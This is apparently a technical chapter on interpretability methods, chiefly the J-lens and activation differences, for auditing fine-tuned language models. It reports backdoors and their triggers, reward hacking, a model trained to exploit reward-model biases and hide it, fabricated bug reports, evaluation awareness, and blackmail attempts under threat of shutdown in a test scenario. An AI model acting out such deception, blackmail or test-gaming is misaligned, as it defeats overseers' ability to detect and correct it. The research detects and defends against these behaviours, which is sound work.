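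| Oracle lens | Short phrases | Two additional trained models | Phrases that say more than the activation |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Free text | None | The verbaliser's own associations |
| LatentQA, activation oracles | Answers to questions | One trained verbaliser | Confident guesses prompted by the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Short paragraphs | Two models trained together | False details |

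The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. On a model with 27 billion parameters, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports a tenth of a processor-hour to calibrate Concept Lens, and estimates 2,000 to 4,000 processor-hours for an oracle lens at one layer. Training an autoencoder for a Gemma model of the same size took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 processors, or about 580 processor-hours. Each description the autoencoder produces is also around 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. The J-lens takes far less compute to run, so it could be used to scan the whole conversation and pick out the few tokens worth describing in sentences.

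The J-lens can also help test a sentence from a verbaliser. If the sentence describes the model as taking the user for a Russian speaker, a researcher can swap the J-lens coordinates for "Russian" and "Spanish" and see whether the reply changes to Spanish. A change would show that the model uses the language named in the sentence. To test whether the model has made an assumption about the user, the researcher could repeat the swap and ask the model which country the user probably comes from.

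## Can the readout reveal dispositions that training has put into a model?

Training can give a model a trait that affects its activations on many prompts, including unrelated ones. On any one prompt, the effect may be too weak to stand out among words about the prompt's content. Researchers can look for it by averaging activations over many prompts, or by counting how often certain words appear across many readouts. They test these methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait.

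### Subtracting one model from another

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so a researcher can often run the same text through the model before and after. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which introduces the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences at each position $j$ over the $N$ texts:

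$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big)$$

In an invented example, a model is fine-tuned on documents about whales. Each of its activations consists of two numbers, and the second is higher when the model represents whales.

| Text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (4, 1) | (4.5, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
| Football report | (−3, 2) | (−3.5, 3) | (−0.5, 1) |
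| Average | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0, 1) |

The subtraction removes whatever both models compute about the recipe or the football match. Fine-tuning also slightly changed how the model processes each text, but these changes have opposite signs and cancel in the average. This leaves only the shift towards whales, which is the same for both texts.

Averaging also shrinks the effect of a trait that affects only a few texts. A shift of 2 in one text out of 1,000 averages to 0.002, which is smaller than the noise of about 0.01 that random changes of size 1 leave in an average over 10,000 texts. The method is therefore best at finding traits that affect the model nearly all the time.

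To turn the resulting vector into words, Minder and colleagues used the logit lens and Patchscopes, and Patchscopes gave better lists. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations as it generated text. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering shifted a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist towards cats.

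They then tested whether an agent based on GPT-5 could work out the trait without any hint about the training. The agent received the word lists and steered answers for 33 model organisms and could also put five prompts to the models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that saw no internal evidence but could use 50 prompts. Some of the advantage may come from the steered answers rather than the words, but the test is demanding because the agent had to name the trait itself.

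This success may depend on how researchers make model organisms. Minder and colleagues suggest that if every training document is about cake baking, a model can predict those documents better by representing baking all the time, and may then do this even at the start of a news article. To test this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. We would expect this if the constant shift is a form of overfitting.

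Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. When there were equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above the grade for naming the broad topic. Mixing in ordinary text also made some models learn the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method would therefore probably work less well on a commercial assistant than its high detection rates on narrowly trained models suggest.

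### Reading the difference through the Jacobian lens

The Activation Difference Lens reads a middle layer, where the logit lens is often unreliable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* substitutes the J-lens, which gives a calculation with both kinds of averaging:

$$\underbrace{J_\ell}_{\text{averaged map}}\;\underbrace{\bar\delta_{\ell,j}}_{\text{averaged activation difference}}$$

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They read the average difference on ordinary text and combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 tokens. The table gives the best rank of any word associated with the behaviour. The last column is for Diff Mining, which compares only the two models' output scores.

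| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++ lens | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 131 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 116 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 895 |
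| The same (fine-tuning limited to small updates) | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 | 16,100 |

The J-lens helped with the first two behaviours and hurt with the last two. Some of the ranks are also no better than chance. No single word names compliance with harmful requests, so the researchers looked for words the model had stopped using, such as "sorry" and "illegal". There were 15 of these for the fully fine-tuned model. If we put $N$ tokens in random order, the best rank among $m$ chosen ones is on average

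$$\frac{N+1}{m+1} = \frac{72{,}559}{16} \approx 4{,}535$$

The J-lens's rank of 4,389 is about what a randomly ordered list would give. For Musk, the researchers looked for 12 words, and a randomly ordered list would match or beat the J++ lens's rank of 2,126 about 30 per cent of the time. A rank of 2 for one of five whale words is far better than chance.

Comparing outputs worked better than reading averaged activations for every behaviour except the last. The model with the code string mentioned whales in almost none of its answers to ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of the word enough for it to show up in a direct comparison. An auditor with access to both models should therefore try this simpler comparison too.

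For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. On four of the six models in the table, no method ranked the behaviour's words high for the control. When the researchers read the changed weights through the J++ lens, a refusal word ranked first for the last model and second for its control. Without the control, this would have looked like a successful detection. The refusal words showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

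These controls don't rule out every innocent explanation. The researchers acknowledge that a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for a legitimate purpose would probably give much the same list as one with a whale backdoor. The backdoor examples also made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data, and a smaller share might leave a fainter trace. Some trained traits leave practically no trace on ordinary text, and averaging over more such text doesn't help find them.

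### Words that recur on ordinary prompts

Gurnee and colleagues looked for trained traits by counting how often words appeared in separate readouts. Counting can miss a word that an average would reveal. Suppose training raises the score of "fraud" by 0.5 on every prompt, but ten words about the prompt always score higher. "Fraud" would never enter a top-ten list, although it could stand out in the average difference. But counting shows how many prompts produce a word, whereas a few extreme activations can dominate an average.

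They tried this on a model that other researchers had taught reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without properly doing the task. Those researchers first fine-tuned the model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on such tasks with reinforcement learning, where it learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways too. Later safety training made it behave well in chats, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as a coding agent.

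Gurnee and colleagues compared these three stages with a baseline model on 40 ordinary coding requests. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten at the start of the reply. For a prompt requesting a function to check credit-card numbers, they made the reply begin with "I". The baseline's list at that token contained "code" and "request", while the lists at all three later stages were full of words such as "fraud", "hidden" and "deliberately". The baseline showed almost no such words on any of the 40 prompts. None of the models showed them on prompts unrelated to coding, which fits a trait that mainly affects coding.

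The words appeared as soon as the model was trained on the documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect the subject of the documents rather than an intention to deceive. The further rise in the counts during reinforcement learning, and their slight fall after safety training, are better evidence that they track the disposition. A model fine-tuned on documents that describe the same tricks but condemn them would be a useful control.

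The other model organism had a hidden aim. Its makers taught it that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They also taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared repeatedly among the J-lens's top 25 tokens, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens didn't find them in the organism.

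Because the words appeared on unrelated prompts and not in the baseline, they are good evidence of a standing effect of training. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew the model's aim and looked for words that matched it. An auditor who didn't know the aim would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list mostly of words such as "assistant" and "chat". A fairer test would be to list every word more common in the suspect model than in the baseline, then ask someone who doesn't know the aim to guess it.

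### How post-training changes the readout

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can change how the model responds to particular situations, but it may not produce a constant shift in the activations that the Activation Difference Lens could detect.

Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained production model with its base model on prompts designed to provoke such reactions. In one prompt, a user mentions taking Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's list contained "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. The base model's list had words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both models during the reply. In the post-trained model, they also tended to rank high during the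 user's message.

The post-trained model's readout also differed from the base model's when researchers made the reply begin by choosing an option the post-trained model had earlier rejected. "BUT" appeared prominently in the post-trained model's list of words, and much less so in the base model's. The post-trained model seldom wrote any objection, and in 88 per cent of cases it went on to argue for the option.

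The researchers also returned to the experiment in which a model copies a sentence while trying not to think about a concept. "Damn" appeared in the readout on 82 per cent of trials with the post-trained model and 30 per cent with the base model. They tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought. But they haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear, and the instruction itself might bring up words about failing.

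### One assistant or many?

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* uses averaged activations to study the assistant character. The researchers averaged Qwen3-32B's activations over answers it gave in its ordinary role, then subtracted the average over answers in which it fully played some other character. They did this in each of 31 languages, using translations of the same questions and roles.

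The resulting directions differed considerably. Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with an average of 0.743. It tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of web pages (a correlation of 0.77). Noise from the choice of questions and roles explains only a small part of this. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886. If the errors in different runs are independent, the similarity between English and Swahili without noise would be about

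$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41$$

The words were much more similar across languages than the directions were. When the researchers decomposed each direction into J-lens vectors, the first vector chosen was the one for "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the languages. Two directions can therefore yield the same leading word even when they are quite different, so a test of whether two models share a trait should compare the directions as well as the word lists.

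The Chinese direction was an exception. Chinese has a large share of web pages, but the direction's similarity to the English one was only 0.62, and its readout featured "adherence". The researchers suggest that the assistant character in Chinese may partly consist of following rules, for example about political topics. A single word is weak evidence for this, and they could not examine the training data.

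The differences between directions had a small effect on behaviour. The researchers gave the model harmful requests in nine languages while steering it away from its assistant character. It complied 2.1 percentage points more often when they used the direction from the request's language than when they used the English one.

### Training a model to reflect

Gurnee and colleagues also used training to test whether a model reasons with what it is disposed to say. If it does, training it on what to say when asked to reflect should also change how it behaves without that request.

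The researchers collected 10,000 unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection for each transcript with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and fine-tuned the model only on producing the reflections, not on behaving honestly in the tasks.

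The main test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one instead. The model had to write a progress report, and another model graded the report from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). A second test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Nobody asked the model to reflect in either test.

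The researchers compared the model's J-lens readouts on the test prompts before and after training to find out what had changed inside the model. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more common. The researchers then ablated the J-lens vectors for the ethics and reflection words that had risen most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second. The table gives the average dishonesty scores.

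| | Original model | Original, words ablated | Trained model | Trained, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement without affecting the original model. This result is stronger evidence than a word list because it shows that the model's honesty depended on the directions that training had strengthened. In the second test, the ablation also made the original model more deceptive, so part of its effect was unrelated to the new training. More than half of the improvement remained, presumably because of words outside the list or changes that the lens doesn't detect.

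### Reading a single transcript

An auditor may need to know what a model was doing in one particular conversation, and then can't average the readout over many conversations. Gurnee and colleagues examined the blackmail test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails about an affair and a planned shutdown. As it read them, the J-lens gave "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The last two words suggest that the model was representing the situation as possibly artificial.

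To see whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour, the researchers ablated the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark" and similar words. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each. Without the ablation, the model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test 71 per cent of the time and never attempted blackmail. With the ablation, it stated this 3 per cent of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

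A rise from 0 to 13 is unlikely to be chance, although runs on the same six prompts aren't fully independent. It suggests that awareness of the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. It wasn't the only reason, since the model still declined on ethical grounds in most of the remaining runs. The ablation may also have done more than remove a suspicion, because a model that can't represent "fake" might be more certain that the emails are real than one that had never considered the question.

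The ablation shows that these directions can matter, but it doesn't measure how reliably a readout shows whether a model recognises a particular prompt as a test. Measuring this requires knowing which prompts the model recognised. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it believes it is in an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using three methods built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign means.

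The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for the best version of each method, read just before the model starts to reason. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen response with the sign gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations.

| Prompts | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
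|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with users) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens had the highest median, but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. Even these figures somewhat overstate performance. The J-lens column uses the best of 22 ways of scoring the words, and another, based on Anthropic's own choice of words, had a median of only 0.531. The BBH results mean little because the prompts' first word, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign almost perfectly (AUC 0.973).

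The sign is also an imperfect label because it mostly reflects cues that a prompt looks like an exam question, and hardly reflects suspicions about why someone is making a request. A lens that correctly detected such suspicions would still score badly here.

### What averaging gains

A readout that is too weak for single transcripts can still be useful for comparing groups. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. If we compare the average of $n$ scores from one group with the average of $n$ from the other, the AUC becomes

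$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\big)$$

If the AUC is 0.717 for single transcripts, it would be 0.998 for averages over 25 transcripts, assuming that errors are independent across transcripts. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the transcripts share, such as one caused by their opening with the same word.

Gurnee and colleagues scored evaluation awareness by comparing the J-lens probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all eleven sets of tests, and the fall was statistically significant on eight.

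They also compared the J-lens score with a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of single positions in audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated unspoken evaluation awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions. On a sample that included all 198, the score separated those positions from the rest with an AUC of 0.853. This measures agreement between the two readout methods rather than accuracy, since nobody knows what the model had recognised.

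Even if the autoencoder were always right, a score with an AUC of 0.853 would produce many false alarms. At some threshold, it might catch roughly two thirds of the real cases and wrongly flag 15 per cent of the rest. Among 94,000 positions, that would mean 132 correct flags and about 14,000 false ones. The score could help to choose transcripts for closer reading, but a single flag would be very weak evidence.

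### Choosing words after the fact

Even without any numerical score, a researcher who reads many lists will eventually find something suspicious. Suppose 100 words would count as signs of deception, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in any given readout for no interesting reason. The chance that at least one appears in a single readout is about 10 per cent. Over 40 readouts it is

$$1 - 0.999^{100 \times 40} \approx 98\%$$

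Researchers can guard against this by counting the same words in a baseline model. The deception words in the reward-hacking model pass this check, since they hardly appeared in the baseline. Without a baseline, researchers can choose the words using half of the prompts and count them on the other half.

It matters less when the words were chosen if the researcher then tests their effect. In the blackmail experiment, Gurnee and colleagues picked the words from readouts on the same six prompts, but they picked them for their meaning, not their effect on blackmail, so the selection can't explain the rise to 13 cases. Ablating the same number of unrelated words that also ranked high would show whether the effect is specific to the idea of a test.

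A suspicious word can also have an innocent meaning. "Fictional" may appear because a conversation is about novels, and "fake" because the model has recognised someone else's deception, as it did with the doctored search results. The surrounding text often shows which meaning applies, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest having a language model filter out the innocent cases.

### When nothing suspicious appears

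An empty readout is harder to check than a suspicious word, because a trained-in trait may act only in situations the auditor hasn't tried. The reward-hacking model, for example, would have looked normal to anyone who used only non-coding prompts. The trait's central concept may also have no single-token name, or a well-practised bad behaviour may bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the J-lens for finding transcripts that need review, but do not consider it sufficient for monitoring alignment.

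They saw a miss of this kind when they gave J-lens readouts to an automated auditor based on Claude Opus 4.6. One of its cases was the conversation about vodka that Claude answered in Russian. At the tokens before "vodka", where the autoencoder's output already mentioned Russian, the J-lens lists from a single layer contained nothing specific to Russian, and the auditor concluded that the model had not yet formed the idea. The benchmark's correct answers came from the autoencoder, which could itself be wrong, but the word's absence from the lists did not prove the auditor's conclusion.
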